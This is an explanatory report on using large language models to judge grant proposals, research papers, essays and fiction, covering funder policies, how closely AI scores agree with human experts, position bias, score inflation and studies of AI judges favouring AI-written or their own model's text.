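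UKRI's Metascience Unit gave a team led by the Open University £106,078 to test AI in four roles, which were screening out weak proposals, acting as a third reviewer, combining the reviewers' opinions, and scoring separate criteria (The Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant*). One set of results on British applications is out. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) concluded that scores from six open models were too weak to replace experts on the final panel, but might help to identify the weakest proposals early.

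Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) revealed on 25 September that CRANE, a cyber security research network that UKRI supports, had used AI to reject half the proposals in a funding call before anyone read them. In its call document, CRANE (2026) had said it "may use AI tools in initial assessment" and that the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. Both statements may have been literally true, but applicants could reasonably have expected a person to read their proposals.

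Ten days later, after a backlash from academics, CRANE agreed to reassess every application (Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026)). UKRI has continued with its own plans. Salmon's *the challenges of grant assessment reform* (2026) describes AI-assisted assessment as one of the measures UKRI is adopting, alongside a commitment to "the centrality of human judgement".

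At a workshop in Brussels in September, more than 40 research organisations discussed the growth in applications, and some were exploring AI-assisted screening, according to Science Europe's *Research evaluation in the era of AI*. Funders can also save time without AI. In a UKRI pilot in which applicants assessed one another's proposals, the wait between deadline and decision fell by 53% to 65%.

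### Why funders keep reviewers away from AI

Funders that use AI may still forbid their reviewers from using it, mainly because of confidentiality. A proposal contains ideas that its authors haven't published, and a reviewer who pastes it into a public chatbot gives those ideas to another company. The Research Funders Policy Group says that reviewers who do this breach the terms on which they agreed to review. NIH also cited confidentiality in a 2023 notice that banned reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques.

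Confidentiality alone would not rule out a model running on the reviewer's own computer. The British funders apply the same reasoning to their own staff, who may process applications with AI tools that the funders have assessed for security. The ERC has a second reason, which it calls non-delegation. Under the ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), reviewers must understand and assess the proposal themselves, so they may not ask even a private model to summarise it, judge its novelty, draft the review or check the review for omissions.

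ERC reviewers may still use AI to search for background information and to polish or translate their reviews, provided they reveal nothing confidential. They may also have a secure tool expand their bullet points into paragraphs, as long as it adds no judgments. This makes the ban on AI drafts very hard to enforce, because a review expanded from bullet points could look the same as one drafted by AI. A detector would not help much, and neither would phrases hidden in the proposal if the reviewer never gave the proposal to the tool.

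UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* lists sanctions that include rejecting someone's pending applications and barring them indefinitely from reviewing. ICML similarly rejected papers linked to the reviewers it caught.

### Whether entrants can find out or appeal

Entrants mostly have only the rights an organiser chooses to give them. ICML let authors ask for reviewers who would not use LLMs. AAAI labelled its AI reviews, but authors could reply to them only if their papers had not been rejected in the first phase. ICLR encouraged authors to report bad reviews confidentially, which is more useful when a review contains an obvious error than when it is merely generic.

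Grant applicants usually have less information. In their joint statement, British funders promise human oversight of final decisions, but they don't promise to tell applicants when AI has processed their proposals. CRANE's call document included no way to appeal, and its applicants got a second assessment because of public pressure.

Data protection law may give applicants some recourse when AI does the judging. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When the regulation allows such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, that person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. British law has similar safeguards. It is unclear whether losing a grant or a prize counts as a significant effect, though the regulation's preamble gives automated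 recruitment as an example. Rejected applicants would also have to find out that no person made the decision before they could use these rights.

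## How closely do AI judges agree with expert human judges?

On research papers, an AI judge agrees with a human reviewer about as well as two human reviewers agree with each other, which is not very well. The best new models may match human raters on student essays. On fiction and poetry, most AI judges do only slightly better than chance at picking the piece that human readers preferred.

### How researchers measure agreement

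Correlation measures whether two judges' scores rise and fall together. It doesn't reflect how generous a judge is, so a judge who gives every entry two points more than a colleague still has a correlation of 1 with that colleague. Average error, the typical gap between two judges' marks for the same entry, does reflect this difference. But if most entries deserve a middling mark, a judge who gives every entry that mark can have a low average error without distinguishing good entries from bad ones.

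When an organiser has accepted some entries and rejected others, researchers can also calculate the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a judge gave a randomly chosen accepted entry a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. A judge who guesses gets 0.5, and one who scores every accepted entry above every rejected one gets 1.

These figures mean little without the same figure for two human judges. Reviewers' scores contain a lot of noise, as the NeurIPS experiments showed, and no judge can predict noise. Suppose each reviewer's score is a shared expert opinion plus an independent error. If two reviewers' scores correlate at r, a judge who knew the shared opinion would correlate with any one reviewer at √r. When r is 0.14, that limit is 0.37, so a correlation of 0.3 would be excellent. It would be poor in a competition where experts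 correlate at 0.8, because the limit there is 0.89.

### Research papers

Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. The two models' scores correlated with each other at 0.49 but with the human scores at only 0.15. Human reviewers' scores correlated with one another about as weakly, at 0.14 on the same papers and 0.18 across the whole conference. Taken separately, GPT-5.1's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.26 and Claude's at 0.12, though with 60 papers these differences could be due to chance. By this measure, the AI judges did no worse than an extra human reviewer would have.

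The correlation of 0.49 between the two models is more worrying. If they agreed only because both had picked up the reviewers' shared opinion, it would be about 0.26 × 0.12 ÷ 0.14, or 0.22. Roughly half of their agreement therefore seems to come from something that human reviewers don't share, although the sample is too small for a precise estimate.

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Six models scored 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for language technology conferences. The models' scores correlated with human scores about as well as human scores correlated with each other.

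| | Baumann and colleagues | Hatzel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 60 | 984, about a third of them rejected |
| Human–human correlation | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| AI–human correlation | 0.15 (0.12 and 0.26 for the two models) | 0.17 to 0.28, depending on the model |
| Human review used for comparison | Every review of the paper | The one closest to the AI's score |
| Prompts | One | Five, averaged here |

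The two studies mostly agree when their AI figures are compared with their human ones. The higher AI correlations in the second study have at least two explanations. Its human reviewers agreed with each other more, which made their scores easier to predict. Hatzel and colleagues also compared each AI score only with the closest human score, which favors the models when a paper has more than one review. Accepted papers had two reviews on average, but rejected papers had only 1.1, so the models seldom had this advantage on rejected papers. On those papers, the models' correlations were just 0.04 to 0.19, compared with 0.41 between humans. The human figure is uncertain because only 26 rejected papers had more than one human review, but the result gives little support to the idea that AI judges are especially good at weeding out weak entries.

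The models look worse when measured by average error. The best combination of model and prompt missed the average human score by 0.65 points on a five-point scale, while giving every paper 2.5 would have missed by 0.68. Averaged over the five prompts, all six models did worse than that constant guess. The study reports an error of only 0.25 for humans, but this is probably too low, because the figure falls to an implausible 0.04 on rejected papers, most of which had a single review.

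AI and human judges can give similar scores for different reasons. GPT-5.4's reviews mentioned about half of the weaknesses that human reviewers had named, but this estimate relies on matching by another LLM, which nobody checked against human judgments.

One encouraging result comes from *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), in which GPT-5.5, a newer model, compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports and five experts judged each pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. A judge whose opinion is close to the consensus can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, but ten pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion.

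Baumann and colleagues also tested how well scores predicted ICLR's decisions, this time using the AI-written reviews that reviewers had submitted. On the 8,015 papers with both human and AI-written reviews, the average human score had an AUC of 0.822 and the average AI score 0.710. Part of this gap is because papers tended to have more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more reviews cancels more noise. On the 1,850 papers with at least two of each, the AUCs were closer, at 0.798 for human scores and 0.751 for AI scores.

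All the reviews of the 8,015 papers combined predicted acceptance decisions with an AUC of 0.884, higher than that of the human reviews alone. The AI reviews may have added useful information, but the decision-makers could see these reviews, so the AUC partly measures how much each kind of review influenced them. If they discounted reviews that looked AI-written, the AI score would predict decisions poorly even if it accurately reflected the papers' quality. Acceptance also doesn't prove quality, since a second committee might have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

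### Inflated scores

GPT-5.1 gave the 60 ICLR papers an average of 7.3 out of 10 and Claude gave them 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3. On ICLR's scale, 4 means just below the acceptance threshold and 8 means a good paper that should be accepted. The models gave these high scores despite instructions to keep "incredibly high standards".

Score inflation doesn't affect a ranking if the same judge scores every entry, but it matters if the organiser has a fixed pass mark or if only some entries get an AI judge. For an entry with three reviewers, replacing one typical human reviewer with GPT-5.1 would raise the average by a full point.

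Not all models mark more generously than humans. Of 18 models that marked student essays in a study described below, 12 were harsher on average than the human raters. An organiser therefore has to measure how generous its own model is. Subtracting a constant from the scores will correct them only if the model is equally generous to good and bad entries.

### Position bias and repeated runs

When an AI judge compares two entries, their order can decide the result. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which LLMs chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film. The models saw each pair in both orders, and the records for 27 runs show which position they chose. In the median run, the model picked the same position both times for 40% of items, which means order decided the choice. This share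 ranged from 8% to 84% between runs. The favoured position also varied. Llama 3.1 70B picked the first text 92% of the time in one run, while GPT-3.5 picked the second about 90% of the time in another.

Suppose a judge always picks whichever entry comes first. If the organiser shows each pair once, the first entry wins regardless of its content. If the organiser shows the pair in both orders, each entry wins once, and the organiser can see that the judge has no real preference and ask a person to decide. More generally, if order decides a share d of comparisons and entry A wins a share c of the rest, A's overall share of wins is

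(1 − d) × c + d ÷ 2.

With d at 40% and c at 80%, A wins 68% of the time, which is closer to 50:50 and makes close contests harder to separate. Showing both orders also doubles the work. Putting each pair in a random order adds no work and favours neither entry in advance, but individual results then depend partly on luck.

A model's position bias can change between runs, so an organiser can't measure it once and then correct for it. When GPT-3.5 judged the same film summaries twice on one day, it picked the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other. GPT-3.5 is an older model, and newer ones may be steadier. Organisers can check by swapping the order of the texts and counting how many verdicts change.

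Marking entries one at a time avoids position bias, but the marks can still change from run to run. Hatzel and colleagues had four open models score each paper three times with the same prompt. For 40.5% of papers, at least one run gave a different score, and for 22.1% the scores were more than half a point apart. Yet the models' overall agreement with humans hardly changed between runs. An organiser who checked only overall agreement would therefore miss that an entrant near the cut-off might pass in one run and fail in the next.

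Averaging several runs reduces this random variation, but not the effect of the prompt. On accepted papers, GPT-5.4-mini's average error was 0.58 with its best prompt and 0.88 across all five prompts. No prompt was best for every model, so organisers would have to test their own prompt on entries that people have already marked.

### Student essays

The best recent evidence comes from essay marking, because examiners have long used a common measure of agreement, quadratic weighted kappa. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) used it to test 22 LLMs on essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. Two human raters reach 0.745 on these essays, and automated scoring systems usually need at least 0.70 for operational use.

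None of the 18 open models reached that level on 1,000 essays, and the best, GLM-5.2, scored 0.604. Two proprietary models did much better, with 0.748 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.734 for Claude Opus 5.5, but they marked only 50 essays, and the 95% range for Fable runs from 0.59 to 0.85. The strongest current models may therefore match human raters. A newer model is not always a better judge, though, as GLM-5.3 scored only 0.50, well below GLM-5.2.

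All the open models bunched their marks in the middle of the six-point scale. They gave 97% of essays a 2, 3 or 4, while human raters gave those marks to 85%. Essays that human raters gave a 6 got an average of 4.0 from the models. This is a serious weakness in a competition, because the models mark down the possible winners the most, and many of them will end up tied with merely good entries.

Rangel and Davalos corrected much of this using 100 essays that people had already marked. They combined the average score of the three best models with essay length, and used the human marks to set the minimum score for each grade. Agreement rose to 0.758, about the human level. But length alone, adjusted in the same way, reached 0.688, higher than any open model without this correction.

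Longer essays in this set tended to get higher scores, and the correlation between length and score was stronger for the human raters (0.73) than for the models (0.42). If the human raters were rewarding length for its own sake, the models' lower agreement with them may partly reflect better judgment, and adding length to the formula copies a human bias.

There is also evidence that models can pick up more about a text than their marks show. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two LLMs with experts who had rated summaries. On fluency, the models' marks agreed with the experts' less than chance would predict, but a simple predictor trained on the models' internal activity agreed with the experts at 0.42 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement. This fits the essay results, in which some human-marked examples improved the scores without any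 change to the models.

### Fiction and poetry

AI judges do well on features of a story that a reader can check. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people and an AI judge assessed 100 stories on features such as completeness, adherence to the prompt, genre, style and tone. The AI agreed with people 89.9% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (91.6%). An organiser could use such a judge to find unfinished or off-topic entries.

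Literary quality is much harder for AI judges to assess. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), by ByteDance's Seed team and collaborators, tested 14 LLM judges on 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts in eight genres, including fiction and poetry. The researchers removed texts with obvious errors and kept only pairs in which at least two of three trained annotators preferred the same text. The LLM judges picked the preferred text 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best reached 68.7% in English, and models that reason at length before answering had no advantage.

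The annotators' preferences weren't arbitrary, though. A small model trained to predict human preferences, which reasoned about the texts before choosing, picked the one the annotators preferred 81.8% of the time in English and 73.3% in Chinese. Two other models of the same type did so only 50% to 63% of the time, so specialised training doesn't guarantee a good literary judge.

Newer general models are not clearly more accurate. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested several on a sample from the same collection, averaging over both orders. GPT-5.2 was right 53% of the time and GLM-5.1 59%. Qwen3-32B, an older and fairly small open model, did best, at 64% when it reasoned first. Giving the judges detailed criteria raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 57% but made little or no difference to the others.

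In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings of 200 short stories from 115 people, most of them not experts, and had Llama 3.3 70B rate the same stories. For the human-written half, the rank correlation between the model's ratings and the people's was 0.31 for elaboration (richness of detail), 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The model gave every AI-written story full marks for creativity and five other qualities, so those marks can't be used to rank the stories.

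Those correlations are hard to interpret, because each story had only about two human ratings and the study doesn't report how well the raters agreed. The 0.16 correlation between AI and human scores in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) is also hard to interpret without knowing how closely two human reviewers would have matched. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes two studies that do report agreement between humans. In one, experts agreed with each other only moderately (0.41) on tests of creative writing, and early models such as GPT-4 had almost no correlation with them. In the other, people agreed well about a story's psychological depth (0.72), and the models' correlation with them averaged 0.51.

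The survey also found that AI ratings rank story-writing systems well but are much weaker on individual stories. Averaging over hundreds of stories cancels out the errors on each one, so an AI judge can correctly identify which model usually writes better fiction and still be poor at picking the winning story in a contest.

AI judges may be particularly bad at noticing what is wrong with a piece. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) asked five leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to find expressions that human readers had marked as novel, and others that readers thought didn't work in context. On a 100-point measure that combines hits and false alarms, the models scored above 40 at finding the novel expressions and below 20 at finding the ones that didn't work.

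Nobody seems to have compared the strongest models of late 2026 with expert judges of fiction while also measuring how much the experts agreed with each other. The essay results suggest that these models could judge fiction better than the ones described here, but essays come with a marking guide and have a narrower purpose than stories.

### What agreement among AI judges is worth

Expert judges are expensive, so researchers sometimes check an AI judge against other AI judges. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) used four LLM judges, which agreed on 88.9% of comparisons between translation systems. The paper treats this as confirmation that the evaluation "captures genuine quality distinctions". The agreement does show that the judges weren't answering at random, but they could all have made the same mistake.

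Classical Chinese poetry has strict rules for tone and rhyme, so some judging mistakes can be checked. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025), Ma, Yao and Haensch had six small open models write Tang-style poems and mark one another's work. The models gave high marks to poems that sounded right but broke the rules, while human experts marked such poems down. The models' agreement was therefore not evidence that the poems followed the rules, though only one expert rated each poem and larger models may know the rules better.

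Shared mistakes also limit what an organiser gains by adding more AI judges. If the errors of n judges correlate at ρ, averaging their scores removes only as much error as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges would. If ρ is 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two. The essay study found much the same in practice. Pooling the three best open models gave a kappa of 0.594 and pooling 17 gave 0.535, both below the best single model.

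Agreement between models could still help an organiser identify a weak model to drop. In the same study, the models that agreed most with the other models also tended to agree most with human raters. But agreement doesn't reveal whether the remaining models all miss the same things.

AI judges can also write very similar comments. Baumann and colleagues measured how similar the reviews of the 60 ICLR papers were in content, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the weaknesses and questions alone, human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.84 for the two models' reviews. Some of the models' comments would fit almost any paper. For example, the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers.

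Both models had the same instructions, which probably made their reviews more alike. At ICLR, where reviewers chose their own models and prompts, AI-written reviews of different papers were only slightly more similar to each other than the other reviews were (0.486 compared with 0.467). Reviews with similar wording can also express different opinions. Even so, running every contest entry through one or two models with a single prompt is much closer to the experiment than to what reviewers did at ICLR.

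Unusual entries have the most to lose when AI judges make the same mistakes. On a mixed jury, one member who loves a strange story can argue for it and sometimes persuade the rest, but several copies of one model are unlikely to include such a member. In the essay study, at least two-thirds of the open models misjudged the same 36 essays by two points or more, and human raters had given 64% of those essays one of the top two marks. A larger panel of these models would have overlooked most of the same writers.

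## Do AI judges favour entries written by AI?

AI judges tend to choose AI-written text over human text on the same subject more often than people do. There is less evidence that a model favours its own writing over another model's, and the newest models differ in whether they do.

An AI judge can pick an AI-written entry for several reasons, which call for different responses. Suppose Claude judges a story contest and ranks a Claude-written story first. If other models would have ranked it lower, Claude may favour text written by Claude, and the organiser could use a different judge. If all the leading models would have ranked it first but human judges would not, the models may all favour AI-written text, and switching models wouldn't help. If human judges would also have ranked it first, it may be the best story.

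Researchers can't tell from the number of AI-written winners whether an AI judge favours its own model's writing, favours AI writing in general, or picks the better entries. To detect a preference for its own model, they have to compare several models as both writers and judges. To tell a general preference for AI writing from good judgment, they need either human judges or tasks with answers they can check.

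### Descriptions of products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of the shared preference in *AI–AI bias*. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Five LLMs (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) each wrote their own version of every text. Each model then chose between the human version and an AI version without being told who wrote either. The researchers asked the models which product, paper or film to recommend, not which text was better written.

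The researchers tried to give the human and AI versions the same content. For products, GPT-4 extracted the facts from the human description and the models wrote their descriptions from that list. For abstracts, the models read the rest of the paper and had to match the length of the original, because otherwise they wrote two to three times as much. The film summaries were less well matched because the models received only the title and year, so an AI summary could differ from the human one in substance as well as style.

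Thirteen research assistants made the same kind of choice, six for each type of text, but only for the versions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Text | AI writer | People chose the AI version | LLMs chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
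| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

People preferred the human-written product descriptions, but all five models picked GPT-4's at least 77% of the time, and one picked them 95% of the time. The gap between people and models was much smaller for abstracts and film summaries, which are closer to competition entries, and there was no gap for GPT-3.5's film summaries. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts to the human ones, so some of the models' preference for them may be justified.

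The human comparison is the weakest part of the study, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. It relied on six research assistants, who could easily have unusual tastes. That probably doesn't explain the 53-percentage-point gap on products, but it might explain the 12-point gap on films. On the other hand, position bias may hide part of the models' preference.

In a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) questioned whether the models were responding to AI authorship, since nothing in the experiment stated who the author was. Laurito and colleagues published a reply on datasets, human judges and future research. They had already said in their original paper that they measured the effects of style and did not assume that the models recognised AI text. Whether the models respond to authorship or style matters for finding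 a remedy, but an entrant who writes without AI is at a disadvantage either way.

Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", in which people have to pay for a good LLM to avoid discrimination by other LLMs. A contest that allows AI could impose this tax on its entrants by using an AI judge. In a contest that bans AI, an AI judge would give an advantage to entrants who broke the rule.

### Do models favour their own text in particular?

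The experiment can also show whether each model especially favoured its own text, because the same five models wrote and judged. To test this, Żatuchin reanalysed the results in October 2026, using a grid of five writers by five judges for each type of text. Models judged their own text in five of the 25 cells and another model's in the other 20.

On products, the models chose the AI version over the human one in an average of 78.8% of cases when they had written it themselves and 77.5% when another model had. The difference is

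0.788 − 0.775 = 0.013,

or 1.3 percentage points. The comparison is fair because each model carries the same weight in both averages. It supplies one of the five own-text cells and four of the other 20, both as a writer and as a judge. If every judge likes GPT-4's descriptions, both averages rise by the same amount, and the same is true if one judge is unusually keen on AI text.

To check whether 0.013 could be chance, Żatuchin recalculated the difference for all 120 ways of pairing the five judges with the five writers. It was at least as large in 29 of them, so it could be chance (p = 0.24). On abstracts, the models chose their own text slightly less often than other models' text (60.5% compared with 61.5%). On films, they chose it more often (67.4% compared with 62.0%), but this could also be chance (p = 0.07). Across all three types of text, the models chose their own an estimated 1.9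 percentage points more often, with a 95% range from −0.8 to 4.6.

These results make a large own-model preference unlikely for these five models. The combined test would have detected an average preference of five points 97% of the time, but it can't rule out a preference of two or three points. The film results are so noisy that on their own they would have revealed a five-point preference less than half the time. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and they were choosing between texts rather than scoring them. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business, but the data are public and anyone can repeat the calculation.

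For comparison, the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did. An organiser worried about AI-written entries would therefore have gained little by picking an AI judge made by a different company from the entrants' model.

Żatuchin applied the same calculation to a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues and found an own-model advantage of 14.8 points. In that experiment, models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved and one written by an LLM. A passage written by the model itself would tend to contain the answer that model would have given anyway, so the model may have been favouring the content rather than its own style. An AI judge could have the same weakness with a grant proposal if it rates claims as more convincing when they match the answers it would give.

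### Recognition, familiarity and quality

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for own-model preference. The first is that models recognise their own writing. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in which models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more strongly. The second is that models favour familiar wording. Wataoka and colleagues found that AI judges give higher scores to text whose wording is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. A model's own wording is usually predictable to it, so it would favour its own text even without recognising it. Familiarity could also explain the shared preference, because text by one LLM is often predictable to another.

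A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this on maths, coding and general knowledge questions, where they could check every answer. Eleven LLMs compared their own answers with those of seven other models. When only one of the two answers was correct and the largest Qwen and Llama models chose their own, they were right more than 95% of the time in maths and 81% to 89% of the time in coding and general knowledge, so most of their apparent self-preference was justified.

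However, these models were bad at noticing their own mistakes. Qwen2.5 72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time on maths problems that it got wrong and the other model got right. The two results are compatible because a strong model is seldom the one with the wrong answer.

Open-ended tasks, such as writing a story or a pitch, have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority vote of three other LLMs as the standard for them. It measured how much more often a judge chose its own answers than the other three chose them. The difference was 41.7 percentage points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answers slightly less often than the other LLMs did (52.3% compared with 54.5%).

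In a check on 100 pairs of answers, people agreed with the three LLMs' verdict 74% of the time. That makes the verdict a usable standard for measuring whether an AI judge favours its own answers. It can't be used to detect a preference for AI text that LLMs have in common, because the three LLMs would probably have that preference too.

### Judges that can't answer the question themselves

A judge that can't solve a problem will probably also struggle to tell which of two solutions is right, so it will often vote for its own wrong answer. A judge choosing at random would do so half the time, so a study that counts these votes as self-preference will find it even when the judge is only guessing.

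Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted only the extra votes for the judge's own answer as own-model preference. In a maths test, Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 31% of being the better answer, five points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5 72B seemed to favour its own by 20 points, but this result rests on only 20 problems.

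According to the ICML version of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, only 51% of the earlier results remained statistically significant after this correction. The paper also reports a figure of 89.6%, but its abstract and lay summary contradict each other on what it measures. An earlier version describes it as the average share of measured self-preference that comes from the judge's uncertainty.

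The correction greatly changed the results of the 2024 summarisation experiments by Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for the worse of two news summaries when they had written it themselves than when another model had. Another LLM decided which summaries were worse, so this doesn't prove that the two models are biased against their own work, but the original finding is no longer good evidence that they favour it.

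Asking an AI judge to score against detailed criteria may not remove the problem either. Pombal, Rei and Martins studied this kind of scoring in 2026, and Chae and colleagues cite them among the researchers who have found self-preference.

### Own-model preference in newer models

Tests of newer judges mostly find that whether a judge favours its own writing depends on the model. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 LLMs compare answers that two other models had rated as equally good. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed little preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own text most strongly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most biased against its own. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues subtracted how often each judge chose a given answer when neither answer was its own.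 This doesn't fully isolate own-model preference, because LongCat's answers may have had a style that every judge would have liked.

To remove the effect of style, Chae and colleagues gave ten LLMs a list of 200 one-sentence story elements and had each model repeatedly pick the 20 it judged most useful for a story. The models then scored their own and one another's selections, without labels, on a seven-point scale. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score, but good selections tended to get high scores from all the models. After controlling for this and for how strict each judge was, the eight judges that could tell selections apart favoured their own by an average of 0.003 points.

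Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against familiarity as a cause, since a model's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But every selection used the same ready-made sentences, so no model was judging its own wording. The experiment shows that models don't favour their own choice of story material, but Wataoka and colleagues' explanation is about wording and may still be right.

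The most recent test did use prose. Popov (2026), *Same Text, Different Filename*, had three leading models write 90 essays, reports and academic texts and mark them out of ten. Gemini 4 Argon gave its own family's texts 0.55 points more than the other pairings of writer and judge would predict, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave its own 0.34 more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave its own 0.28 less. With only three models, these estimates depend heavily on the assumption that a judge's strictness and a writer's appeal simply add up. The effects were consistent across topics, though, and Gemini favoured its own family on all 30. An organiser can't assume that the models it would use today will show the same small or absent effect as the 2024 models.

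Job applicants, like competition entrants, may write with the same model that assesses their work. Xu, Li and Jiang studied this in hiring in 2025, and Żatuchin summarises their finding as an own-model bias that varied between models.

It can also be unclear which models count as "the same". Developers often train one model on text generated by another, and *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges favour models trained on output from the judge itself or from a related model. An entrant could therefore benefit from an AI judge's preference for its own model's writing while using another company's product.

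### AI reviewers and AI-written research papers

In *LLM-REVAL*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested AI judges on whole research papers. They took 100 human-written ICLR submissions, ten on each of ten topics, and had DeepSeek models write a matching paper from each one's keywords. Three newer models then reviewed all 200 papers, each simulating the whole review process with three reviewers, author replies and a final summary. A paper needed an average score of 6 out of 10 to be accepted.

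| AI reviewer | Average score, human papers | Average score, AI papers | Human papers accepted | AI papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

The differences in average score are small, but they changed many decisions because many papers were close to the threshold. A preference among AI reviewers for their own model's writing is unlikely to be the main cause of the differences. DeepSeek models wrote the AI papers, but GPT-5.5 gave them a larger advantage in average score than the DeepSeek reviewer did.

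The AI papers also described experiments that nobody had run. Because running them would have been expensive, Li and colleagues had an LLM predict the results and capped the predicted improvements at the size of those in the matching human paper. Two of the three AI reviewers still accepted 71% of these papers. A person reading only the text might not have noticed either, but a research funder would want a judge that could tell a sound study from a plausible description of one.

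To find out whether the AI papers deserved their scores, Li and colleagues picked the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had most favoured the AI paper. Thirteen people with graduate training in computer science compared the papers without knowing who had written them, and two people judged each pair. They chose the human paper in 56.7% of the judgments and the AI paper in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

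That is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. The percentages come from 30 judgments, 17 for the human paper and 10 for the AI one. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. The pairs were also chosen for their extreme score gaps, which is where the AI reviewers' scores were probably furthest off, so people would be likely to disagree with them even if the AI reviewers were unbiased overall. The check shows that a large score gap in favour of an AI paper doesn't reliably mean the paper is better, but it can't show how much of the AI papers' average advantage was undeserved.

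Style seems to account for part of the preference. When an LLM rewrote 40% of the text of human-written papers while keeping the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

Tone or subject may matter too. The AI reviewers scored human papers that exposed failures or risks, such as audits of unfair software, 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers that proposed new methods, depending on the model, even though human reviewers had rated the two groups equally. Among the AI-written papers, those with more negative words in the abstract scored higher, and their overall tone stayed positive. A funder that wants critical or safety research could therefore lose good proposals by letting an AI judge screen them.

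None of this evidence comes from a real story contest. The closest result is from Tutone and colleagues' study, where the judge gave every AI-written story full marks for creativity, but that judge was a single, fairly old model.

### Labels that tell the judge who wrote an entry

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the ten models that a selection of story elements was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", whether or not that was true. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, while the real source made no measurable difference. Compared with their earlier scores, given without labels, six of the models raised their scores for the "own" label and lowered them for the other. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

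The effect also appeared in research proposals. Chae and colleagues had the ten models write 90 proposals and another LLM rewrite them in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Few organisers would attach such a label deliberately, but a disclosure statement might have the same effect if an entrant writes "I used Claude" and Claude is the judge.

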